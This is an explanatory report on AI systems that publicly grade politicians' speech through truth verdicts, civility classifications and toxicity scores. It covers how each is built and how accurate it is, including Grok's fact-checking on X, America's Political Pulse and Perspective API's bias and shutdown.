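# AI systems that publicly grade political speech: their legitimacy and how they fail

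## What it means for a machine to grade political speech

An AI system grades political speech when a model assigns a mark to something a politician said and someone publishes that mark under the politician's name. The mark can be a truth verdict, which labels the accuracy of a factual claim with a term such as "false" or "half true". It can be a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that predicts how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful. It can also be a civility rating, which sorts statements by how the speaker treats opponents, whether or not the speaker is right. Some publishers combine many marks into a summary grade, which is a single letter, percentage or rank for everything a legislator said in two years.

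People graded political speech before machines did. The St. Petersburg Times, a Florida newspaper, launched PolitiFact in 2007 to rate the accuracy of politicians' statements, but its journalists could check only a small part of what candidates said. A language model can process every press release, newsletter and post that a legislature produces. People still write the model's instructions, set the rules for choosing statements and put the results on a website. In this report, "grader" means the model and all of this human work, because a politician who complains about a bad grade may object to any part of it.

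Newspapers and platforms also score speech without publishing the scores. Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a comment from 0 to 1 on attributes such as toxicity, insult and threat, according to Moderation API, a company that sells a replacement. Jigsaw says The New York Times used a tool built on Perspective to assist its human reviewers. Such a score helps an employee decide what to do with a comment, and the public may never see it. It becomes a grade when someone publishes it alongside the name of the politician who made the comment.

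Researchers score politicians too, usually to learn about politics in general. Motte measured the toxicity of 3 million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2017 and 2022 to find out how offensive language affects the attention and votes they receive. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) used models to classify congressional messages and track trends in partisanship. A misclassified tweet hardly affects a trend across millions, provided that the errors are not biased in one direction, but it matters much more to the member who wrote it if a public dashboard counts it against her. Research and grading can be hard to separate. Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026) analysed 2.2 million statements from the 118th Congress in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, and Lelkes and Westwood also help run a laboratory that publishes similar classifications with a profile page for each legislator.

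Scorecards of legislators' votes are much older than AI grading of speech and resemble it in some ways. The Club for Growth's *2025 Scorecard Methodology* describes a score from 0 to 100 for votes on economic policy. Votes are on the record, so the compilers' judgment goes into choosing which votes to count and which side to favour. Those choices can still strongly affect the grades. In Florida in 2026, a report card from two progressive groups gave an A to 36 legislators, all Democrats, and a passing grade to one Republican, while other scorecards rated the same people quite differently (The Capitolist, *Florida voting scorecards produce different results*, 2026). PoliScore uses a similar method, in which a language model grades bills and the site applies those grades to the legislators who sponsored or voted on them. Grading speech takes an extra step, because somebody has to interpret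 the words before anyone can count them.

### The main systems

PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter has six levels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "Pants on Fire". It was the model for much that followed. People still run it, and PolitiFact's application to the IFCN, an international network of fact-checkers, lists 14 full-time editors and reporters. In October, the scorecard on PolitiFact's *2026 Midterms* (2026) page showed 96 checks, with 4 rated "true" and 32 rated "false".

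Fact-checkers began to automate the search for claims well before they automated verdicts. *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) described tools that transcribed speeches, picked out factual sentences, matched them to earlier fact-checks or fetched relevant statistics. One of them, from the Spanish site Newtral, monitored the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians. Journalists still decided what was true. Truth-bot, a small project in beta, uses language models from three companies for every step, from choosing claims to producing the published verdict.

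On the social network X, users tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, under a post and ask "is this true?" Grok usually answers in public within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant, between February and September 2025. Its own sample, from January and February 2026, covers 24,439 posts that Grok answered about. Grok called 40% of them true and 38% false, gave a mixed answer on 20% and declined to judge the rest. Grok was still answering in October 2026, although at busy times only paying subscribers could get replies. *Asking Grok* (2026) describes these exchanges as a fast layer of public checking alongside Community Notes.

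In Community Notes, X's correction scheme, volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since July 2025 X has let developers enrol AI note writers, though people still do the rating. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, which wrote 7.4% of all notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that users could see in the first three weeks of May 2026.

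America's Political Pulse is a dashboard from the Polarization Research Lab, a group of political scientists and communication scholars. AI models sort what members of Congress say into five categories: personal attacks, policy discussion, constructive debate, accomplishments and bipartisanship. The Lab says it updates the dashboard weekly and has data going back to 2022. Rovine reports in *A New Tool Shows Few Elected Officials Spend Their Time Creating Conflict* that the Lab's founders hope citizens will use the data when they vote.

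The Dignity Index scores a passage from 1, for contempt that calls for violence, to 8, for dignity for everyone no matter what. UNITE, an American nonprofit, designed it. *The Dignity Index Utah Pilot Project Technical Summary* (Ball, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot during Utah's 2022 campaign in which trained students scored candidates by hand. AI tools were only planned at that point. The Index is in use in 2026, and Dignity.us' *First-ever Dignity Barometer* (2026) reports that thousands of educators, students, business leaders and officials have been trained since the Index launched.

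Bridge Grades gives each member of Congress an A, B, C or F for collaboration across party lines. Its *Methodology* combines bill sponsorship with counts of bipartisan statements and personal attacks, and takes those counts from America's Political Pulse. A mistake by the Pulse's model can therefore affect a letter grade on another organisation's website. In The Fulcrum (2026), Bridge Grades used its grades to follow "bridgers" and "dividers" through the primaries towards the November midterms. Perspective, by contrast, is shutting down, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service.

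### From a sentence to a grade

A grader collects statements, chooses which to grade, splits them into segments, classifies each segment, combines the results and publishes them. For example, suppose a member of Congress says in a speech, "Senator Hale, that spineless crook, voted against the flood relief bill," and the official record confirms Hale's vote.

The publisher first chooses which channels to cover. America's Political Pulse covers floor speeches, press releases, newsletters and posts on X, so it would not count an insult on cable television. This choice affects the results because politicians adjust their tone to the audience. Jacob and colleagues found personal attacks in 1.8% of posts on X but 0.5% of segments from the floor. A grader that covered only floor speeches would make Congress look much more polite than one that also covered X.

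Systems differ in who or what handles selection, the choice of which statements to grade. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* says that its journalists look for claims that are verifiable, significant and likely to spread, and that they more often check the party in power. On X, the user who tags Grok under a post makes the choice. In the Dignity Index pilot, four students per debate picked passages after being told to find each candidate's most dignified and most contemptuous moments, and the project team decided what to release. The Pulse avoids the problem by classifying everything it collects. Truth-bot uses a model to sort every sentence into check-worthy, opinion or unimportant. In those categories, Hale's vote is check-worthy, while "spineless" is opinion, which a truth grader does not rate.

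How a speech is cut into segments affects its attack rate, the share of segments that contain an attack. Jacob and colleagues used segments of about two sentences, so a speech of 200 sentences yields about 100 segments. Four insulting sentences produce an attack rate of 2% if they fall in pairs within two segments, and 4% if they are spread over four.

The three kinds of grader classify the sentence differently. A truth grader picks out the factual claim, checks it against the voting record and returns "true". A toxicity model scores the wording and might return 0.8, because many readers would find "spineless crook" rude. A civility grader looks at whom the words target. Jacob and colleagues define a personal attack as a statement that targets an identifiable person or group and criticises character, motives or integrity instead of policy or official acts. The sentence meets both conditions.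 It would probably score 3 on the Dignity Index, the level for attacks on moral character.

So one sentence can get the grades "true", 0.8 for toxicity and "personal attack" without any contradiction. A small change in wording can change one grade but not another. If the speaker had called Hale "a senator whose vote is for sale", the toxicity score would probably drop because the words are milder, but the accusation of corruption would still be a personal attack. It would be one even if Hale had been convicted of bribery, because Jacob and colleagues deliberately ignore whether an accusation is accurate.

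The verdict depends heavily on the written rules. Suppose the speaker had said Hale "voted against every relief bill ever written", and Hale had supported one of them. Truth-bot's instructions require the model to take absolutes literally, so the verdict would be "false". PolitiFact's principles allow politicians some "license for hyperbole", and its editors could reasonably let the line pass. Each publisher decided in advance how to treat exaggeration, and the facts about Hale don't determine which approach to take.

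The publisher also chooses the formula for combining the marks. If truth-bot could decide nine claims in the speech and rated five true, its headline would read "56% True", in yellow. The calculation would exclude claims it could not verify. On the Pulse, the sentence would add one attack to the speaker's total, which is 0.5% of a legislator's record of 200 segments. Ball and colleagues warned against averaging Dignity Index scores because the students had deliberately picked extreme passages, but some news outlets averaged them anyway.

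Publication is the last decision, and the graders differ in how many people review the model's output first. Grok's answer appears without human review. An AI-written Community Note waits for human raters. America's Political Pulse turns its grades directly into a ranking. Its 2024 bipartisanship list ranked Jon Ossoff first among Democrats with 25.72% and Mitt Romney first among Republicans with 18.47%. Ossoff's Senate website carries a copy of Polarization Research Lab's *Elected Official Monitoring* (2024).

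### Measuring a grader's mistakes

Researchers usually test how well a model classifies by comparing its labels with those people give the same sample. In a hypothetical sample of 200 segments, human coders label 20 as personal attacks. The model flags 25 segments, including 15 of those 20. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, which here is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the real attacks that the model found, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Politicians get blamed for attacks they did not make when precision is low, and escape blame for attacks they did make when recall is low.

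Overall accuracy hides both problems. The model and the humans agree on 185 of the 200 segments, or 92.5%, which sounds excellent. But a useless model that never flagged anything would agree with the humans on 180 segments, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

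The humans flag 10% of segments and the model flags 12.5%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on a flag 1.25% of the time and on no flag 78.75% of the time, for a total of 80%. Kappa is then (0.925 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.63. For the model that never flags anything, kappa is zero. Kappa can also measure agreement between two people. Two coders for Wack and Warren sorted 100 of Grok's answers by whether Grok had said true, false or mixed, or had declined to answer. They agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.76, and disagreed about what verdict Grok had given in the rest.

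Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are. In the example, the model wrongly flags 10 of 180 harmless segments, about one in eighteen. If the same model graded 10,000 segments with only 100 attacks, a rate closer to that of the real Congress, it would find 75 of the attacks and wrongly flag 550 harmless segments, so precision would fall from 60% to 12%. Jacob and colleagues report 98% precision and 92% recall for their own classifier, but a precision figure means little unless one knows how rare attacks were in the test sample.

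Scales with ordered levels need a different measure. Suppose that two raters score three passages on the Dignity Index, one giving 2, 5 and 7 and the other 3, 6 and 8. Kappa is zero because they never choose the same level, even though their scores are only one point apart on each passage. The intraclass correlation takes this closeness into account by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the passages rather than between the raters. Here it is above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ball and colleagues used it for the full eight-level scale and kept kappa (in Fleiss's version, for more than two raters) for the simpler question of whether a passage fell in the dignified or the contemptuous half. Both statistics measure whether raters apply a set of instructions alike, so agreement can be perfect even when half the electorate would reject the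 definition of contempt in those instructions.

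## Truth verdicts

A publisher who labels a politician's claim "false" asserts that the evidence available at the time contradicts the claim as the publisher understood it. The label does not mean the politician was lying. In the National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality*, Glenn Kessler, who wrote The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, and Louis Jacobson of PolitiFact explained that they generally avoid the word "lie" because it implies that the speaker knew the claim was false.

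The more favorable labels usually depend on completeness as well as accuracy. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version of PolitiFact's scale. On it, a "true" statement is accurate with nothing significant missing, a "mostly true" one is accurate but needs clarification, and a "half true" one is partly accurate but leaves out important details. So a politician can get a lower rating for leaving something out, even if everything she said was accurate.

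A false claim conflicts with the evidence. A misleading claim may be accurate word for word but leaves an ordinary listener believing something false. A claim is unproven if evidence could settle it but nobody has found enough yet, and unverifiable if no evidence available at the time could settle it. Few graders have a label for each of these. PolitiFact's six levels don't include "unproven", so DeVerna and colleagues added a seventh option, "Not Enough Information", for their models. Volunteers who write Community Notes can only mark a post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading".

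Graders also disagree about whether to give speakers the benefit of the doubt. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so an unsupported claim can earn a bad rating. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, had its raters do roughly the opposite, marking a claim "false" only if clear evidence contradicted it and "true" otherwise, even in ambiguous cases. These two rules could give an unproven accusation opposite verdicts even if everyone agreed about the evidence.

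### Four difficult statements

Suppose a governor's opponent says, "This tax will close half our hospitals by 2030." Nobody can verify that before 2030, so "false" is the wrong label even if the closures seem very unlikely. A grader can check related facts, such as whether hospitals are losing money now or whether any analyst has forecast closures on that scale. It would then be grading a claim about the present, and should label its verdict that way.

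The governor replies, "Crime fell because of my sentencing law." Police records can show whether crime fell. Whether the law caused the fall is harder to establish, since that depends on how crime would have changed without it. Researchers can test the causal claim by comparing the state with similar states that passed no such law, so the claim is usually unproven rather than unverifiable. If crime fell just as fast in those states, the claim looks doubtful, but a verdict of "false" would still overstate the evidence. "Half true" would be defensible, although readers couldn't tell from it which part was true.

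Her opponent then says that murders in the governor's home town doubled last year. They rose from one to two. As the American Press Institute warns journalists, "A number may be correct and still be misleading." A grader that compares the sentence with police records will return "true". One that assesses what listeners would conclude might return "half true" or "misleading", but that requires a judgment about how people interpret the sentence, which police records can't provide.

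Truth-bot and PolitiFact differ on how literally to read a speaker who exaggerates. Wilde and colleagues found a real case in which a chatbot had written that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Their human experts rated the claim true, while their AI judge rated it false. The judge was right about the word "all", but the experts may have thought the sentence was close enough.

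### The dispute over ambiguous facts

Difficulties like these led the political scientists Uscinski and Butler (2013) to reject fact-checkers' methods in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. Fact-checkers give a single verdict to a statement that contains several facts, and they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. Uscinski and Butler argue that both practices rest on an unstated assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. If that were true, politicians could not genuinely disagree about facts. But political facts are often open to interpretation, so when a politician's claim conflicts with the facts as the fact-checker sees them, the fact-checker mistakes a real disagreement for some degree of lying.

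DeVerna and colleagues print an example of a compound statement, a congresswoman's claim that the government shutdowns of 2013 and 2018 "cost our economy billions of dollars each". PolitiFact rated it "true", although it contains two separate estimates and a claim about cause. PolitiFact also rated as "mostly false" Mike Pence's statement that American abortion law is closer to that of China and North Korea than to that of Western Europe. Whether he is right depends heavily on which features of the laws one compares.

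The inference from these habits to the assumption behind them is weaker. An editor may give a compound statement one rating because readers want one, while knowing that the facts need interpreting. A six-level scale also leaves room for statements that are neither simply right nor simply wrong. Fact-checkers who avoid the word "lie" are not obviously treating every error as a lie, though a label like "Pants on Fire" makes it hard for readers to tell the two apart.

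Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, replied to Uscinski and Butler in 2015 with *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*. She criticised their sampling and said they had generalised from anecdotes without counting how often the bad practices occurred. She also presented a study in which different fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, and argued that fact-checking is important as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

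Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't establish accuracy, because fact-checkers who share political biases would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about contested causes.

Both sides seem right about some claims. PolitiFact gave "Pants on Fire" to a post alleging that a video showed Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", and that post is false however one interprets it. Uscinski is right about the hospital prediction. He is also right that two fact-checkers who agree may both be wrong. But if they give the same claim opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, unless they read the claim differently. Disagreement between fact-checkers is therefore useful evidence of error or ambiguity.

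Automation can deal with part of the complaint. Wilde and colleagues used a model to split each chatbot answer into claims with one checkable assertion apiece, so that no single verdict has to cover several facts. This doesn't help much with the governor's sentence about crime. A grader can easily check "crime fell" by itself, but the governor wanted credit for causing the fall.

### How far human fact-checkers agree

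A model's score can only be as good as the human verdicts it is based on. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Both had checked only one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods, but much less often in the ambiguous middle of the scale. An earlier version of the paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, 2017) reported a kappa of 0.52 and called this much too low for social science. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, responded that assigning a rating is an editorial method, not a scientific one, and that editors' standards may drift over time.

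Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a more encouraging conclusion from a much larger sample. They used software to search 22,349 Snopes and PolitiFact articles and found 749 claims that both sites had checked. The sites gave identical ratings to 521 of these, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228. In 98 cases the ratings differed because the sites use different scales, with Snopes adding labels such as "Scam" and "Satire". In 59 the sites had focused on different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were not quite the same. Most of the rest differed because of timing, and the researchers found only one real contradiction.

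That last number overstates the agreement a politician would see. Snopes rated "false" a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact rated a nearly identical claim "mostly false", because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up even though their salaries had not. Lee and colleagues count this as a difference in focus, but choosing the focus is part of grading, and a public scorecard would show two different ratings. The sample matters too, because Snopes spends much of its time on hoaxes and viral rumours, which are easier to settle than the claims in a presidential debate. Lim's result is probably closer to what a grader of politicians should expect.

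Fact-checkers also choose different statements to check. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* looked at 513 statements by Donald Trump that PolitiFact rated "half true" or worse, and 116 of them were missing from The Washington Post's database of his false and misleading claims. Outright conflict was rare, since the Post's database contained only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true".

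In the most recent data on agreement, Wilde and colleagues had specialists with fact-checking experience judge whether about 300 claims from chatbot answers were true or false. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts in the same project reached 0.72 when they judged whether an answer was politically neutral. Most of the disagreement about truth came from differences in how strictly the specialists applied the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and reasonable people could differ on how many states must have said so for the claim to be true.

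These figures limit what a machine's score can mean, but a machine can still score above them. Suppose two fact-checkers each answer true-or-false questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect machine would agree with each of them 80% of the time. That is higher than the human agreement rate, yet the machine would still appear to be wrong on a fifth of the questions. A machine that had learned to copy one fact-checker would score even higher against that person.

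### How well models do

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose a label. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. The score is macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

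A model with 60% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of 0.67. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the labels equally, so a model can't do well by getting only the common labels right. Random guessing among six labels would score about 0.17 at best.

Without search or extra evidence, the standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source. The sources that the OpenAI models cited leaned left.

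DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the summaries most similar to each claim. GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90 with nine summaries; Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a score of 0.27 without them. The average improvement across all the models was 233%.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the system fetched six summaries, they included the article about the claim being tested 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to find the right entry and copy the label. This is useful because politicians repeat themselves, and a grader could match a new speech to an old fact-check. But DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to information, not by how they reason about it, and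 the experiment can't show this when the information includes the answer. Web search has a similar problem. Even without the database, GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

Claims that nobody has checked yet are a harder test for chatbots. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false stories before and after it published its own articles on them. After its article on some fake images of Earth came out, Grok and one Gemini model used it to correct their answers, but two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong answer.

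The models in DeVerna's study date from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer one has done better on an easier version of the task with only two categories. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to estimate how misleading claims that PolitiFact had checked were, then counted everything above a cut-off as false. The macro F1 was 0.725. The model caught 90.8% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated "false" or "mostly false". It recognised only 65.7% of those rated "true" or "mostly true", so it called about a third of the accurate claims false.

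Wilde and colleagues found the same tendency in an AI judge that combined GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and could search the web. Its macro F1 against the experts' final labels was 0.69, and it marked too many accurate claims as false. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had labeled false and the experts had labeled true. In 60% of those cases, the judge was right or the claim was genuinely ambiguous, so some of the judge's apparent errors were the experts' errors. Including the cases where the experts had agreed with the judge from the start, about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. But "defensible" covers ambiguous claims, which makes it a generous standard for publicly labeling a politician's statement false.

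The explanation that comes with a verdict can also contain mistakes. When Wilde and colleagues asked four chatbots more than 3,000 questions about politics in May 2026, their judge found at least one false claim in 8.9% of answers from GPT-5.5, 24.6% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9% from Grok 4.3. The answers contained 11 to 19 claims each, and fewer than 5% of each model's claims were false. The ranking deserves some caution because GPT-5.5 was also part of the judge.

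Models do worse when the evidence is inconclusive, which is when a grader should answer "unproven". In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash what German and Dutch parties stood for, and controlled which documents the models saw. They scored the answers for faithfulness to the documents, impartiality and suitable confidence. In the German test, the average score was 97% with clear evidence, 86% when the relevant passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when the documents contradicted each other. Reporting a party's position is simpler than judging whether a politician's claim is true, so graders may well do worse.

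Some tests can't detect a bias towards rating claims false. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about stories that China, Russia and Iran had spread since December 2025. All of the stories were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have passed.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

The best evidence about public verdicts comes from X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted the requests to Grok and Perplexity, compared the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, and tested in a survey experiment whether the answers change what people believe.

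In the February 2026 version, which used a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. The two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true while the other called it false. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' rate of agreement with each other.

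For the newest version, from September 2026, Wack and Warren used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. They report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, more than half of it because the humans agreed less often and the rest because Grok's score rose. With so few posts, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. Based on the newer figures, Grok seems to agree with a professional fact-checker about as often as another professional would. But the professionals disagree on about two posts in five, so even when Grok gives a confident verdict, a fact-checker might well have given a different one.

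Grok's verdicts are also hard to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers linked to or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support at all. PolitiFact, by contrast, publishes an article with each rating, so a politician who objects can see what she has to rebut. *Asking Grok* found that the bot's replies typically reach only small audiences, so the damage from a bad answer on X may be limited.

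Grok's live verdicts could be unstable in its first months as a public fact-checker. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute, and it variously placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. Before users added a Community Note to the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and its answers improved, although some still called the footage real.

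People also ask Grok about a very different mix of claims from the one fact-checkers choose. Wack and Warren found that, of the posts Grok rated either true or false in early 2026, it rated 51.4% true. That figure relies on Grok's own verdicts, but they also had Perplexity rate a sample of the same posts. Excluding posts Perplexity couldn't resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Professional fact-checkers look mainly for suspicious claims, and only 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, is an exception at 73.7%.

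Community Notes cannot tell the public that a post is accurate, because X's code lets a note appear only if its author classified the post as potentially misleading. In Wack and Warren's sample, volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts were accurate, and X displayed none of them. Grok, by contrast, can publicly confirm a politician's accurate but widely doubted claim within about a minute.

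How often a "false" verdict is right also depends on the mix of claims. In the PolitiFact sample, where nine claims in ten were false or mostly false, only about 4% of GPT-5.4's "false" verdicts fell on accurate claims. If it made errors at the same rates on 1,000 posts of which half were accurate, roughly the mix that people bring to Grok, it would correctly call 454 posts false and wrongly call 172 false. More than a quarter of its "false" verdicts would then be mistaken.

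## Toxicity scores

A toxicity score predicts how readers will react to a comment. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw built the tool for comment sections, where moderators want to keep people talking. It doesn't measure whether a statement is true or fair, which a voter may want to know about a senator's speech.

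The model learns from people who read comments and mark the ones they find toxic. If six raters out of ten call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a training set of 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. For each comment the model guesses a score p, and training adjusts the model to shrink the gap between p and the label y, measured by the cross-entropy loss:

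loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

With a label of 0.6, the loss is 0.98 if the model outputs 0.9 and 0.87 if it outputs 0.3. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model outputs 0.6. So the model minimizes its loss by predicting the share of raters who would object.

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would find it toxic. The score does not measure harm. Hardly any readers would call that insult dangerous, yet it would score higher than a veiled threat that only half of them noticed, which could do far more damage.

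Researchers disagree about whether the scores can be read as probabilities. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an influential test of language models, treated them that way because Jigsaw had calibrated them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the comments were toxic. On such data, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. But if only 5% of a legislator's posts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same score implies odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

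*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above met the study's standard for toxicity, a median rating of at least "moderately toxic". That standard is stricter than asking whether a comment is toxic at all, which may explain some of the gap. But it doesn't explain why Perspective gave a score of 0.83 to "holy shit, you are perfect!", which every rater found harmless.

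### What is replacing Perspective

Perspective will shut down within weeks. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it is not helping users migrate. No single service has replaced it. Detoxify, an open model, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation with Perspective's scores of 0.85 for Detoxify and 0.72 for OpenAI's moderation service, which sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Users of open "guard models" such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma write the definition of harm into the prompt. The advice on the support forum for Discourse, a program for running online forums, is to switch to a general language model.

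Perspective scores given to politicians in different years may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the texts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. A senator's average could therefore fall between two elections because she became more polite or because Jigsaw changed the model. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts, but nobody will be able to rerun a disputed score after December. OpenAI's service could cause the same problem, since the company can change the model without renaming it.

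### Where the score misleads voters

The most direct evidence on politicians comes from a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, that compared Perspective's scores on congressional tweets with human judgments of incivility. The agreement was poor, with F1 no higher than 0.33 at any cut-off the researchers chose. A grader with 33% precision and 33% recall would have about the same F1, and two-thirds of the tweets it flagged as uncivil would be flagged wrongly.

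Perspective receives only text, without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. If a congresswoman reads out a threat she has received in order to condemn it, the model gives it the same score as if she were making the threat herself. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that the documentation left out, so a grader that submitted a whole press release would grade only its opening paragraph.

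Toxicity models can score harmless sentences as toxic when they contain words that often appear in abuse. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier test of four older models, two of them commercial moderation services, on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The models got between 18% and 40% of these right.

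The opposite error, missing hostility that is politely worded, may matter more to voters. A candidate who says "families of that faith would be happier in some other country" uses no rude words and might well get a low score. In *Detecting Divisive Language*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect language that attributes political disagreement to group identity. The models detected kinds of polarising speech that toxicity scores don't capture.

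Toxicity scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. A grader of India's parliament that relied on Perspective would penalize members less for insults in Hindi than for the same insults in English.

### Dialect and the raters' politics

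The best-known studies of dialect bias date from 2019. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Maarten Sap's group found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Raters who knew a tweet's probable dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found similar bias with all five. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open model, toxic-bert, still scores African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average, though this average doesn't show how many posts would cross a given cut-off.

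*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Conservatives found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) and posts with swear words more offensive (0.17). Agreement with a set of racist beliefs predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts more strongly than political leaning did (−0.51). The results for posts in African American English were much weaker. Black and white raters did not differ on them, although conservatives rated such posts somewhat more offensive in a second study with 571 posts.

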